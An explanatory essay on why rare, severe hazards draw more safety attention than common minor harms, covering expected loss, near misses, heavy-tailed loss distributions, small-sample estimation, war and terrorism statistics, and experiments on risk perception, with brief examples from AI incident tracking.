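# Why rare disasters dominate safety attention while minor harms dominate incident records

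## Incident counts, severity and attention

Safety specialists describe a hazard by how often it causes harm and how severe that harm is. Many hazards rank high on one measure and low on the other. Cuts, bruises and petty frauds are common, and they fill the records that employers, regulators and researchers keep. Disasters are rare or have not happened yet, but they take up a large part of safety briefings and public debate about dangerous technologies. Since time and money for safety are limited, it matters whether this mismatch between records and attention is a mistake.

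Safety training for university laboratories often focuses on events other than the most common injuries. *Analysis of injury data to improve safety and training* (Simmons, Matos and Simpson, 2017) found that cuts and punctures were the most common laboratory injury at Iowa State University over fourteen years, making up a quarter of the total. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, made a 24-minute film for universities about three accidents: a flash fire that killed a research assistant, a poisoning that killed a professor, and an explosion in which a graduate student lost three fingers (*CSB Releases New Video on Laboratory Safety at Academic Institutions*, 2011).

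The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) shows the same pattern. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was in danger of outrunning human control, and he made controlling it the main goal of Britain's coming G20 presidency (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Between May and July of that year, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, added 148 entries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists scams and impersonation as the largest group.

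### Frequency, severity and expected loss

Frequency is how often a kind of event happens per unit of exposure, such as per year or per hour worked. Exposure matters because a large laboratory will have more accidents than an equally careless small one. American employers therefore divide their injuries by hours worked and multiply by 200,000, the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. The result is the recordable injury rate, which excludes injuries that needed only first aid. *By the Numbers* (2020), an article for clinical laboratory staff, gives a 2018 rate of 3.1 for their workplaces. At that rate, a laboratory with twenty full-time staff would have about one recordable injury every nineteen months. The 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database are not adjusted for exposure, so their number can rise because AI is doing more harm, because more people use it, or because someone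 searched harder for cases.

Severity is how much harm one event does. People usually measure it in deaths, lost working days or money, and use a rating scale where none of these fits. In *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, classes an injury as minor if it keeps someone from normal work for less than three days and serious if it does so for more than three. Amputations and loss of sight are major injuries, and death ranks above them. For AI, where the harm may be a ruined reputation or a wrongful arrest, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

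Severity scores involve a good deal of judgment. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the severity of the same ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Expected loss, the long-run average harm per year, is frequency multiplied by average severity. A flood that comes once in twenty years and does £2 million of damage has an expected loss of £100,000 a year. So do pipes that burst ten times a year and do £10,000 of damage each time. The flood costs nothing in most years, but when it comes, it costs as much as two decades of burst pipes. FEMA, the American emergency agency, uses the same arithmetic for its *Expected Annual Loss*. It multiplies the value exposed to a natural hazard by the hazard's yearly frequency and by a loss ratio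 from past events.

### What happened and what could have happened

Realised severity is the harm an event did, and potential severity is the harm it could plausibly have done. If a worker turns the wrong valve because the valves all look alike, and boiling water pours onto an empty floor, the realised severity is almost nothing. The potential severity is a bad scald, because a colleague could have been standing there.

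A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Incident Investigation*, from the American workplace regulator OSHA, also uses the term "close call" for a case in which a worker might have been harmed if circumstances had been slightly different. AI has near misses too. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April includes a case in which a sepsis alert, reportedly AI-generated, prompted staff to give a dialysis patient intravenous fluids that may have been unsafe for that patient, and a clinician stepped in.

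Official advice is to respond to incidents according to their potential severity. The Health and Safety Executive tells employers to decide how deeply to investigate from the potential consequences and the chance of a repeat, since it is "often pure luck" whether an unsafe situation ends in an injury. The University of Utah likewise encourages supervisors to rank near misses by what they could have led to. But according to RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, most businesses still base the extent of an investigation on the injury that resulted. The essay *You’re missing your near misses* describes a similar pattern in software companies, where failures get more attention the more damage they do. Near misses do no damage, so they get very little attention, and often only a handful of people know about them.

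Potential severity also has a weakness. Someone has to imagine it, so two investigators can look at the same wet floor and picture different accidents. It is also unclear what counts as a near miss. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in 2024, one reader of the software essay asked whether every earlier update had been a near miss too. The essay's author replied that the term covers only events that somebody recognised as close. By that definition, the number of near misses depends partly on how alert people were.

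Some severity scales combine harm that happened with harm that almost happened. In the AI Incident Database, "critical" harm includes cases in which many people "were or were almost killed". This is a reasonable way to flag events that deserve study, but it means that the number of critical entries doesn't measure how much harm AI has done.

### Shares of incidents, harm and attention

A kind of event has a share of all incidents, a share of the total harm, and a share of the attention, and these can differ greatly. People who say that safety work has its priorities wrong usually compare two of these shares, and often the wrong two. The table gives invented figures for a large university's laboratories, counting a death as 6,000 lost working days, or about twenty-five years of work.

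| Kind of event | Events per year | Lost days per event | Lost days per year | Share of incidents | Share of expected harm | Share of a one-hour briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts and bruises | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 98% | 24% | 17% (10 min) |
| Serious burns and fractures | 2 | 20 | 40 | 2% | 19% | 8% (5 min) |
| Fatal explosion | 0.02 (one in 50 years) | 6,000 | 120 | 0.02% | 57% | 75% (45 min) |

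Cuts, in the first row, account for 24 per cent of expected harm and 17 per cent of the briefing, so the briefing seems to cover them a little too lightly. The briefing would look absurd if judged by incident counts, since cuts make up 98 per cent of incidents.

Each incident type's share is based on a count of reports, so it depends on who files them and under which category. When Simmons and colleagues re-sorted the later Iowa State reports by their descriptions, animal injuries overtook cuts as the largest group.

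Calculating shares of harm requires a unit of harm as well as a count of incidents, and the choice of unit can change which incidents rank highest. Counting only deaths attributes all the harm to the explosion in the table and none to the cuts, while measuring harm by first-aid supplies used would probably reverse the ranking. A ten-year record will also most likely contain no example of an event that happens once in fifty years, so anyone who calculates shares of harm from that record will give the event a share of zero.

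Attention is the hardest of the three to measure, and researchers make do with stand-ins:

- Training time. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology uses the Chemical Safety Board's film as general safety training, and HKUST's *General Laboratory Safety Video* lists the timings. The three accidents take up about 16 of the 24 minutes.
- News coverage. For Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), the researchers counted articles in three American news outlets that mentioned each of fifteen causes of death. Heart disease and cancer made up 56 per cent of those deaths and 7 per cent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism took more than half of the coverage.
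- Budgets. The American government's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British sum, as the Associated Press reported.
- Stated concern, which pollsters collect by asking people what worries them. Our World in Data cites polling in which nearly six in ten Americans still call international terrorism a critical threat.

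Each of these is an imperfect measure of attention to disasters. The Chemical Safety Board used the Texas Tech accident to teach general lessons about running a laboratory, so not every minute of a film about an explosion is about explosions. Simmons and colleagues likewise recommend using stories of real accidents to help people remember their training. A budget for AI safety may pay for work on fraud and cyberattacks as well as loss of control.

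It is also not obvious that attention should match harm. Our World in Data does not ask newspapers to cover causes of death in proportion to the deaths they cause, and a safety officer has a stronger reason not to divide attention that way, because what matters is how much harm the next hour of effort would prevent. If briefings about explosions are part of why explosions are rare, cutting them could increase harm even where the current harm is low. But forty-five minutes on explosions is too much if nothing taught in the briefing makes one less likely, however large their share of the harm. Share of expected harm is still a far better guide than share of incidents, which counts a cut finger and a death equally.

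### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that people misjudge rare events. A disaster is new and vivid, and its victims have names and stories, whereas heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so the news about it would be the same each morning. Our World in Data describes a loop in which readers choose dramatic stories and news organisations supply more of them to keep their readers. If misjudgement is the main cause, people will give rare events more attention than their share of the harm warrants, even when good figures are available. The remedy would be to move effort back towards common harms.

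Another possibility is that the attention is justified because rare events carry most of the expected harm. In the invented university, the explosion makes up 0.02 per cent of incidents but accounts for 57 per cent of the lost days. That share is based on one explosion every 50 years. If it happens once in 500 years, the share falls to about 12 per cent, and a ten-year record would probably look the same at either rate.

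Warnings about AI depend on this kind of reasoning, with less evidence. Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which The Straits Times quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute said it believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. A count of past scams can't confirm or refute this.

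The records may also be misleading. No government agency or association of universities systematically tracks safety failures in American academic laboratories, according to Undark's *Warning* (2016), and some states exempt public universities from reporting injuries. Even where reporting is compulsory, people skip it. In a 2012 survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about a quarter of laboratory workers admitted to an injury they had never reported. Records also depend on what their keepers set out to collect. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed 120 explosions, fires and chemical releases in laboratories nationwide over about ten years, while Iowa State alone logged 1,497 laboratory incidents in fourteen years. Someone who read only the federal list would overestimate the share of laboratory incidents that are explosions, fires or chemical releases.

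Collections of AI incidents have the same problem. Atherton warns that clusters in the database partly reflect what its editors chose to research. For example, a run of entries from Kosovo came from a deliberate search of the local press. The OECD builds its AI monitor from news articles, and it lists a UN official's warning about AI risks alongside reports of actual harm. By contrast, legal duties to report cover only the most serious cases, as TIME noted in January 2026.

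Minor injuries such as cuts often go unreported, which makes small harms look rarer than they are, so the true gap between incidents and attention is wider than the recorded one. The recorded gap can also be too wide, because some records contain no disasters where disasters are possible. Under the standard formula in FEMA's *Annualized Frequency*, for example, a small district with no recorded tornadoes would get a tornado frequency of zero, even though one could still strike it.

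These explanations are compatible, since each concerns a different step between an event and the attention people pay to it. Suppose staff at the invented university report only half their cuts, and the real number is 200 a year. The explosion's share of the expected harm then falls from 57 to 46 per cent. In that case the records were misleading, the explosion still accounts for more expected harm than any other kind of incident, and a briefing that spends 75 per cent of its time on the explosion still gives it more than its share.

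## How rare events can make up most of the expected harm

### A laboratory with three hazards

A very rare event, like the explosion at the invented university, can account for most of the expected harm. A second invented example quantifies how little an employer can learn about such an event from its own records. Suppose a laboratory has three hazards. Staff cut themselves 100 times a year, and each cut causes 1 unit of harm, which might be an hour of lost work. A serious burn happens once every 5 years and causes 200 units of harm. A fatal fire happens once every 200 years and causes 50,000 units of harm.

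| Hazard | Events per year | Cost per event | Expected loss per year | Share of incidents | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts | 100 | 1 | 100 | 99.8% | 26% |
| Serious burns | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Fatal fires | 0.005 | 50,000 | 250 | 0.005% | 64% |

Only about one incident in 20,000 is a fire, but fires account for nearly two-thirds of the expected loss of 390 units a year.

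The manager of this laboratory would probably never learn that from its own records. The chance of a year without a fire is 199 in 200, so the chance of 20 years without one is about 90 per cent. Records from 20 such years would show about 2,000 cuts and four burns, with an average loss of 140 units a year, little more than a third of the true figure of 390. If one fire broke out in those 20 years, the average would jump to 2,640, nearly seven times the true figure.

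As at the university, the ranking depends heavily on the assumed frequency. If fires come once in 500 years instead of once in 200, their expected loss falls to 100 units a year, the same as for cuts. The chance of 20 years without a fire would then be 96 per cent instead of 90, so a clean record barely helps the manager choose between the two rates. The estimated loss per fire matters just as much. If a fire every 200 years caused a loss of 20,000 units instead of 50,000, the expected loss from fires would also equal that from cuts.

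### Heavy tails

A laboratory fire can scorch a bench, destroy a building or do damage anywhere in between. The spread of accident sizes determines how much of the total harm the worst accidents cause. Human height has a narrow spread, so the tallest 1 per cent of adults account for only slightly more than 1 per cent of all the height in a population. When losses have a heavy tail, the largest 1 per cent can account for a much greater share of the total. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, imagine that American heights kept roughly their present average but had a heavy tail. Nearly 60,000 Americans would then be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

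The Pareto distribution is the simplest model of a heavy tail. If the smallest event has size m, the chance that an event is larger than x is (m/x)^a, where a is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. Events twice as large are four times as rare when the index is 2, but only twice as rare when it is 1.

The fraction of events larger than x is p = (m/x)^a. Weighting each event by its size lowers the exponent by one, so these events cause (m/x)^(a−1) of the total harm. Eliminating x shows that the worst fraction p of events causes p^(1−1/a) of the harm. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) derives the same rule for the share of wealth held by the richest people. The rule holds only if a is above 1, because otherwise the average harm is infinite.

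| Tail index a | Share of harm from the worst 1% of events | Share from the worst 0.1% | Events smaller than the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 1% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% | 81% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% | 93% |

At an index of 1.1, a safety officer who prevented every event except the worst 1 per cent would remove only a third of the harm.

Few real hazards follow this rule over their whole range. Newman warns that the pattern usually holds only above some minimum size, so the percentages in the table describe only events above that minimum. Other distributions can also look very similar to a Pareto distribution. Wildfires on American federal land, for instance, span six orders of magnitude in size, but the largest are rarer than a pure Pareto distribution would predict.

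### Why short records usually look too good

If a hazard has a heavy tail, its true average depends on events that most short records do not contain. With a tail index of 1.1, about 37 per cent of 100-event records will include nothing from the worst 1 per cent, and the averages of those records will typically be about a third of the true average. Recording one of the worst events doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average size within the worst 1 per cent depends on a few very large events. The median event in that group is only about a sixth as large as the group's average.

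Short records are accurate on average, though, because the few that contain a very large loss overshoot by enough to balance the many that fall short. In the three-hazard laboratory, nine managers in ten would see losses of about 140 units a year, and the tenth would see 2,640 or more. But each manager has only one record, and it is most likely one of the low ones.

Longer records improve estimates of average harm, but only slowly when the data are heavy-tailed. In *How Much Data Do You Need*, Taleb (2018) calculates that an average of 30 observations from a bell curve is as reliable as an average of 543 from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3. If the tail index is about 1.14, where a fifth of events cause roughly four-fifths of the harm, the same reliability requires more than a billion observations.

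Sometimes the record contains no events of the relevant kind. The "rule of three", which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gives a quick upper limit on the probability of such an event. If an event has not happened in n trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability per trial is at most 3/n. To derive the rule, note that if the probability per trial is r, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1−r)^n. Setting that equal to 5 per cent and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

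Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a damaged major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They thought it was too early to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

For the laboratory, 20 years without a fire gives an upper limit of 3/20, or about one fire every seven years. At 50,000 units a fire, the expected loss would be 7,500 units a year, thirty times the true figure. The same record is also compatible with no fire risk at all. The manager would need 1,500 years without a fire to be 95 per cent confident that fires cause no more expected harm than cuts. Together, 150 laboratories could collect that much experience in ten years, but the result would apply to this laboratory only if the others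 were equally safe.

Planners who treat an upper limit as a best estimate can greatly overestimate a risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for medical scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent, although the old dye caused reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients. If doctors start with the old dye's rate as a rough guide to the new one's and then update on the 167 patients, they get an estimate of 0.022 per cent, about one-eightieth of the limit.

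High estimates are not always the cautious choice either. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns for rare metabolic disorders without a false alarm when Smith's daughter tested positive. The rule of three gives a high false-alarm rate, which would put her chance of having the disorder at only 1.8 per cent. Winkler and colleagues' lower estimate of that rate, which drew on medical experts as well as the record, raised her chance to 5.3 per cent. They advise using all the available information and reporting the whole range of uncertainty instead of a single worst case. That is sound, but it requires a starting estimate, which the old dye provided and a disaster with no close precedent may not.

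### Measured tails

Deaths from terrorism have a heavy tail. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968, which killed an average of 4.35 people each. Attacks that killed more than 12 people fitted a tail index of about 1.4. By the share rule, the worst 1 per cent of these larger attacks would cause roughly 28 per cent of the deaths from them. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 alone killed 2,749 people, about 7 per cent of all the deaths in the data.

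It is less clear how the tail continues beyond the largest attacks on record. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) removed the New York attack from a similar database and estimated the chance of at least one attack that deadly (2,749 deaths or more) between 1968 and 2007. They drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks and fitted a curve to the upper end of each. A Pareto-type curve gave a chance of 30 to 35 per cent, while a log-normal curve, whose tail eventually thins out faster, gave 11 per cent. The 2007 study had rejected the log-normal, but Clauset and Woodard found that it fitted the larger attacks about as well as the Pareto. Even with data on 13,274 attacks, the estimate varied about threefold with the choice of curve.

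Other statisticians doubted that the method measured its own uncertainty correctly. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested it on simulated data with known answers. The method's 90 per cent ranges should have contained the right answer nine times in ten, but in two of the six set-ups they did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. In one of these two, the method tended to make the tail too heavy. Another published comment (2014) on the same paper objected to relying on history alone. It noted that a forecaster using past records in 1864 would have expected no murders of American presidents in the next 40 years, when in fact three were assassinated.

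Wars appear to have a much heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They estimated a tail index of about 0.67, which would imply an infinite average if deaths had no upper limit. Because a war can't kill more people than there are in the world, they used the world's population as the limit and scaled up past deaths to match it. They calculated that the true average was about two to three times the average of the recorded wars, depending on which smaller conflicts they left out.

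Historical death tolls are unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million. But a heavy tail is fairly easy to detect even in poor data, because it depends on orders of magnitude. When Cirillo and Taleb repeatedly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, the average still looked infinite in more than 99 per cent of the trials.

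Their result matters for the "long peace", the claim that the decades since 1945 show a lasting decline in war. In their data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were about 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one is weak evidence of a change. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), which covers wars between states since 1823, similarly concludes that the statistics have not yet shifted enough to show whether post-war efforts at peace have worked or failed.

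Research on how wars grow may explain why a few are so much deadlier than the rest. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Yearly death counts since 1946 show that a conflict was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. A few such increases can turn a small war into an enormous one. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, however, which helps explain why fewer civil wars reach an extreme size.

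No single tail index fits all conflicts. A worldwide comparison cited in *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) found values that correspond to tail indexes from about 0.4 to 4.2. At an index of 4.2, the worst 1 per cent of events would account for only about 3 per cent of the deaths.

Losses from industrial accidents can be just as concentrated in a few events. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946, counting each death as $6 million. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the total. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median cost of accidents that caused at least $20 million in damage fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the tail of the cost distribution became much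 heavier, with an index of about 0.55. A manager who tracked only the typical accident would have seen an improvement while the potential for an extreme loss grew.

The nuclear industry argues that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones, because operators change their designs and procedures after each major accident and the next one happens at a different sort of plant. Wheatley and colleagues reply that people and companies in every field learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses. Both arguments have some merit. The accident rate per reactor did fall substantially between the 1970s and the late 1980s. But only 59 accidents since 1980 were large enough to include in the analysis of the tail, so another accident as large as Fukushima, or a few more decades without one, could change the results considerably.

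### Road deaths and airline deaths

Rare events do not always cause most of the harm. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes killed about 1.19 million people worldwide in 2021, or more than 3,000 a day. According to the International Air Transport Association, airline accidents killed 244 people on board in 2024, about as many as road crashes killed every two hours in 2021.

Most fatal road crashes kill one or two people, and the deadliest airline accident in history, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583. Air travel would need more than five accidents of that size every day to kill as many people as roads do. The number of people on an aircraft also limits the deaths on board, so roads would still kill far more people even if we had severely underestimated how often airliners crash. That limit doesn't apply to people on the ground, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed,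 but accidents very rarely kill many of them.

These are total deaths, and people travel much further by road than by air. A traveller comparing the danger of a single journey by each would need deaths per kilometre or per trip. A government deciding where to save lives has more reason to look at the totals, along with how many deaths each safety measure would prevent.

### When the average is infinite

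A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less has no finite average. If events are grouped into bands by size (1 to 10 units, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on), the index determines how much each band adds to the average. At an index of 1.5, each band adds about a third as much as the band below it, so the total approaches a finite limit. At an index of 1, every band adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. At 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the one below it, so the total grows even faster.

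Any actual set of records has a finite average, but, as Newman explains, that average can vary enormously from one set to another, so it is a poor guide to what the next set will look like.

In practice, losses nearly always have a ceiling. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that a company cannot lose more than it is worth and that an earthquake can release only so much energy. A ceiling makes the average loss finite, but the average may depend heavily on how high the ceiling is. Suppose losses start at 1 unit and have a tail index of 0.5. If no loss can exceed 10,000 units, the average is 199. If the ceiling is 1 million, the average is 1,999. Only one event in 100 reaches 10,000 units, so more often than not a record of 50 events would include none that large, and nobody could tell from it which ceiling was right.

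The best-known dispute over such averages concerns climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the small chance of a climate catastrophe could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. His argument begins with uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Scientists have to estimate both the likely warming and the spread of possibilities around it from limited data. Uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely than if the spread were known, and more data reduce this effect without removing it.

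Weitzman combined that heavy tail with a standard economic assumption, that a lost dollar hurts more the poorer people are. In the form he used, the harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. As outcomes get worse, their probability then falls more slowly than their harm grows, so the expected loss is infinite. Taken literally, his "dismal theorem" would justify giving up almost everything today to make a climate catastrophe slightly less likely. In the version of the paper published in 2009, he also makes a more modest claim, that heavy tails can matter more than discounting (giving future costs less weight than present ones), which had been the main dispute in climate economics.

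William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution is important, but he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. In another paper, he explained that the infinite loss comes from combining a heavy tail with unlimited exposure. If the tail is thinner or the possible harm is limited, the expected loss is finite, and economists can compare it with the cost of cutting emissions.

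Nordhaus seems to be right about the infinity. People accept small risks of death to save time or money, which would make no sense if they treated death as an infinite loss. A society that treated its own collapse as an infinite loss could not choose between two policies that each left some chance of it. Weitzman (2011) himself wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

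But setting a limit on the harm does not make the calculation reliable. In the earlier example, the average loss was finite under both ceilings but differed tenfold between them. Two economists could likewise agree on every observed effect of warming and still calculate very different expected losses, because they disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be or how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Part of Weitzman's argument therefore holds even when the expected loss is finite. For a hazard with a heavy enough tail, that loss can depend mostly on assumptions about events that nobody has observed.

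## Experiments on how people judge rare and common dangers

Most people judge a danger by their impression of how often it happens and how bad it would be, without ever calculating an expected loss. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments comparing these impressions with the statistics. The idea that people misjudge rare events comes largely from these experiments.

### Estimates of deaths from 41 causes

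In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from 41 causes, including botulism (a rare form of food poisoning), tornadoes and heart disease. For one experiment, they recruited 74 people through the University of Oregon's campus newspaper. As a guide, they told 40 that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. They excluded four people who gave extreme answers and averaged the rest in a way that limits the influence of very high guesses.

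| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate, road-accident hint | Average estimate, electrocution hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated deaths from the rarest causes and underestimated deaths from the most common ones. Heart disease killed about 370,000 times as many people as botulism, but the groups' estimates imply ratios of only about 70 and 240.

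When two causes of death were about equally common, people also tended to give the more dramatic one a higher estimate. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, yet both groups thought tornadoes killed at least five times as many. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, but both groups thought it killed about a quarter as many.

The numbers depended heavily on the hint. The group given the higher figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Syphilis killed about 410 people, but one group estimated 717 and the other 338. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people in four equivalent ways how deadly various causes were. People ranked the causes in much the same order each time, but their numbers varied enormously. People's rankings of dangers are therefore better evidence than their numerical estimates.

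Vague knowledge alone may explain the first error. Someone who knows little about botulism can't guess far below two deaths a year but can easily guess hundreds too many, which would push estimates for rare dangers up. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) points out that estimates shift towards the middle in the same way in studies of many other kinds of frequency. The shift was absent when Lichtenstein and colleagues asked about the frequency of common English words, which people meet every day. Overestimating botulism therefore doesn't prove that people have a special fear of rare dangers. The second error is harder to explain this way, since vague knowledge should affect estimates for tornadoes and lightning about equally.

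Telling people about these errors did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed 56 students 19 pairs of causes that earlier students had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked them to do better. About half the students also read an explanation of how publicity and vivid images can mislead people. On average, 54 per cent of those who read the explanation improved on the earlier answer to a pair, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not. A safety officer's general warning about bias would probably do little to correct staff's sense of proportion. The experiment did not test whether giving people the actual figures would help.

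### Availability and the news

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already proposed a general explanation for such errors, which they called the availability heuristic. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common events are easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. For example, someone who has just seen *Jaws* may overestimate the chance of a shark attack.

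News coverage is a likely cause of these misjudgments. Lichtenstein and colleagues examined 184 issues of the local daily, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, from alternate months of 1975. The newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide killed more Americans. It reported 49 deaths from heart disease, which killed 39 times as many people as homicide, and none from diabetes or breast cancer. Our World in Data's 2025 count of American news articles shows a similar imbalance.

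It is less clear that readers' estimates follow the news. Hertwig and colleagues noticed that researchers had mostly used availability to explain results after the fact, without deriving predictions from it and checking them. They tested four explanations:

- People count the deaths they can remember among family, friends and acquaintances.
- People go by how familiar a cause of death sounds, which depends on how often they have read about it.
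- People keep a rough mental tally of how often each cause occurs, and their answers drift towards the average.
- People know only the broad category, such as disease or accident, and judge each cause by what is typical for that category.

The first two are versions of availability. To get predictions from them, the researchers asked 40 people to count the deaths they could recall in their own circles, and searched an archive of German newspapers for mentions of each cause of death. Then 45 students in Berlin chose the deadlier cause in each of 106 pairs. They were right 71 per cent of the time, while guessing would give about 50 per cent. Other students compared cancers or infectious diseases.

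Remembered deaths and the rough tally predicted the students' choices best and almost equally well, so the results do not show which of the two people use. Newspaper mentions predicted the choices less well, except for cancers. Remembered deaths also matched the actual figures fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. Availability may therefore be a reasonable method when people draw on their own circle, at least for dangers common enough to have struck someone they know.

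Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, re-examined the claim that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, which Lichtenstein and colleagues had never tested statistically. Pachur sorted their causes into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones, and found two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both news coverage and people's estimates. In all three countries, the media gave dramatic causes more prominence than the death figures warranted, but people ranked these causes too high only in the American data from the 1970s. Together, the three data sets favoured no effect of drama on people's estimates by about seven to one.

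These are only two more studies, and Pachur compared rankings, which can miss smaller distortions. But most of the other studies that had collected estimates without measuring coverage also showed no effect of drama. The popular claim that sensational news makes people overestimate sensational deaths now looks doubtful. People who know that homicide is rare can still talk about it often, and Pachur says the news may still affect what people worry about and what governments discuss.

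### Dread

People judge a danger by more than how many deaths they think it causes. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists who ran the 1978 study, and his colleagues also studied why some hazards feel riskier than others. They asked people to rate a range of activities and technologies for overall risk, and for characteristics such as whether people choose to be exposed and how many deaths a single accident could cause. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of related ratings, to reduce them to two main dimensions.

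The first factor, dread, is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and usually fatal, and when they think it is imposed on people who get little benefit from it. The second, unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new or invisible, that have delayed effects, or that scientists do not understand well. Nuclear power scored high on both factors and bicycles scored low. Dread was much more closely related than unknown risk to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

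Professional risk assessors' ratings followed yearly deaths more closely than the public's did. They rated nuclear power much less risky than the public did, but surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier. Ordinary people expected nuclear power to kill very few people in an average year and many in a disastrous one, so they had not simply overestimated its yearly toll. Low death counts in ordinary years can't disprove their belief about how severe a disaster could be.

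Familiarity seems to reduce dread even when a danger is severe. Hertwig and colleagues quote William Simpson, the medical officer for Aberdeen, who complained in 1882 that the public thought little of measles, whooping cough and scarlet fever, though they were the most serious diseases. "Their very frequency makes them less dreaded," he wrote.

### Probability neglect

Dread would distort priorities less if people scaled it down for unlikely events, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that they often fail to. He used the term "probability neglect" for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is, especially when emotions are strong. He claimed that large differences in probability change people's behaviour far less than they should, not that people ignore probability altogether.

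Part of his evidence came from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. In one of their experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 per cent preferred the kiss. When the chance of getting the chosen prize was only 1 per cent, 70 per cent did. This should not happen under standard theories of choice, because the lower chance applies equally to both prizes. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that the thought of an emotionally rich outcome attracts people almost as strongly at 1 per cent as at much higher odds.

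Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* and did not replicate the result. In their study, 51 per cent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction.

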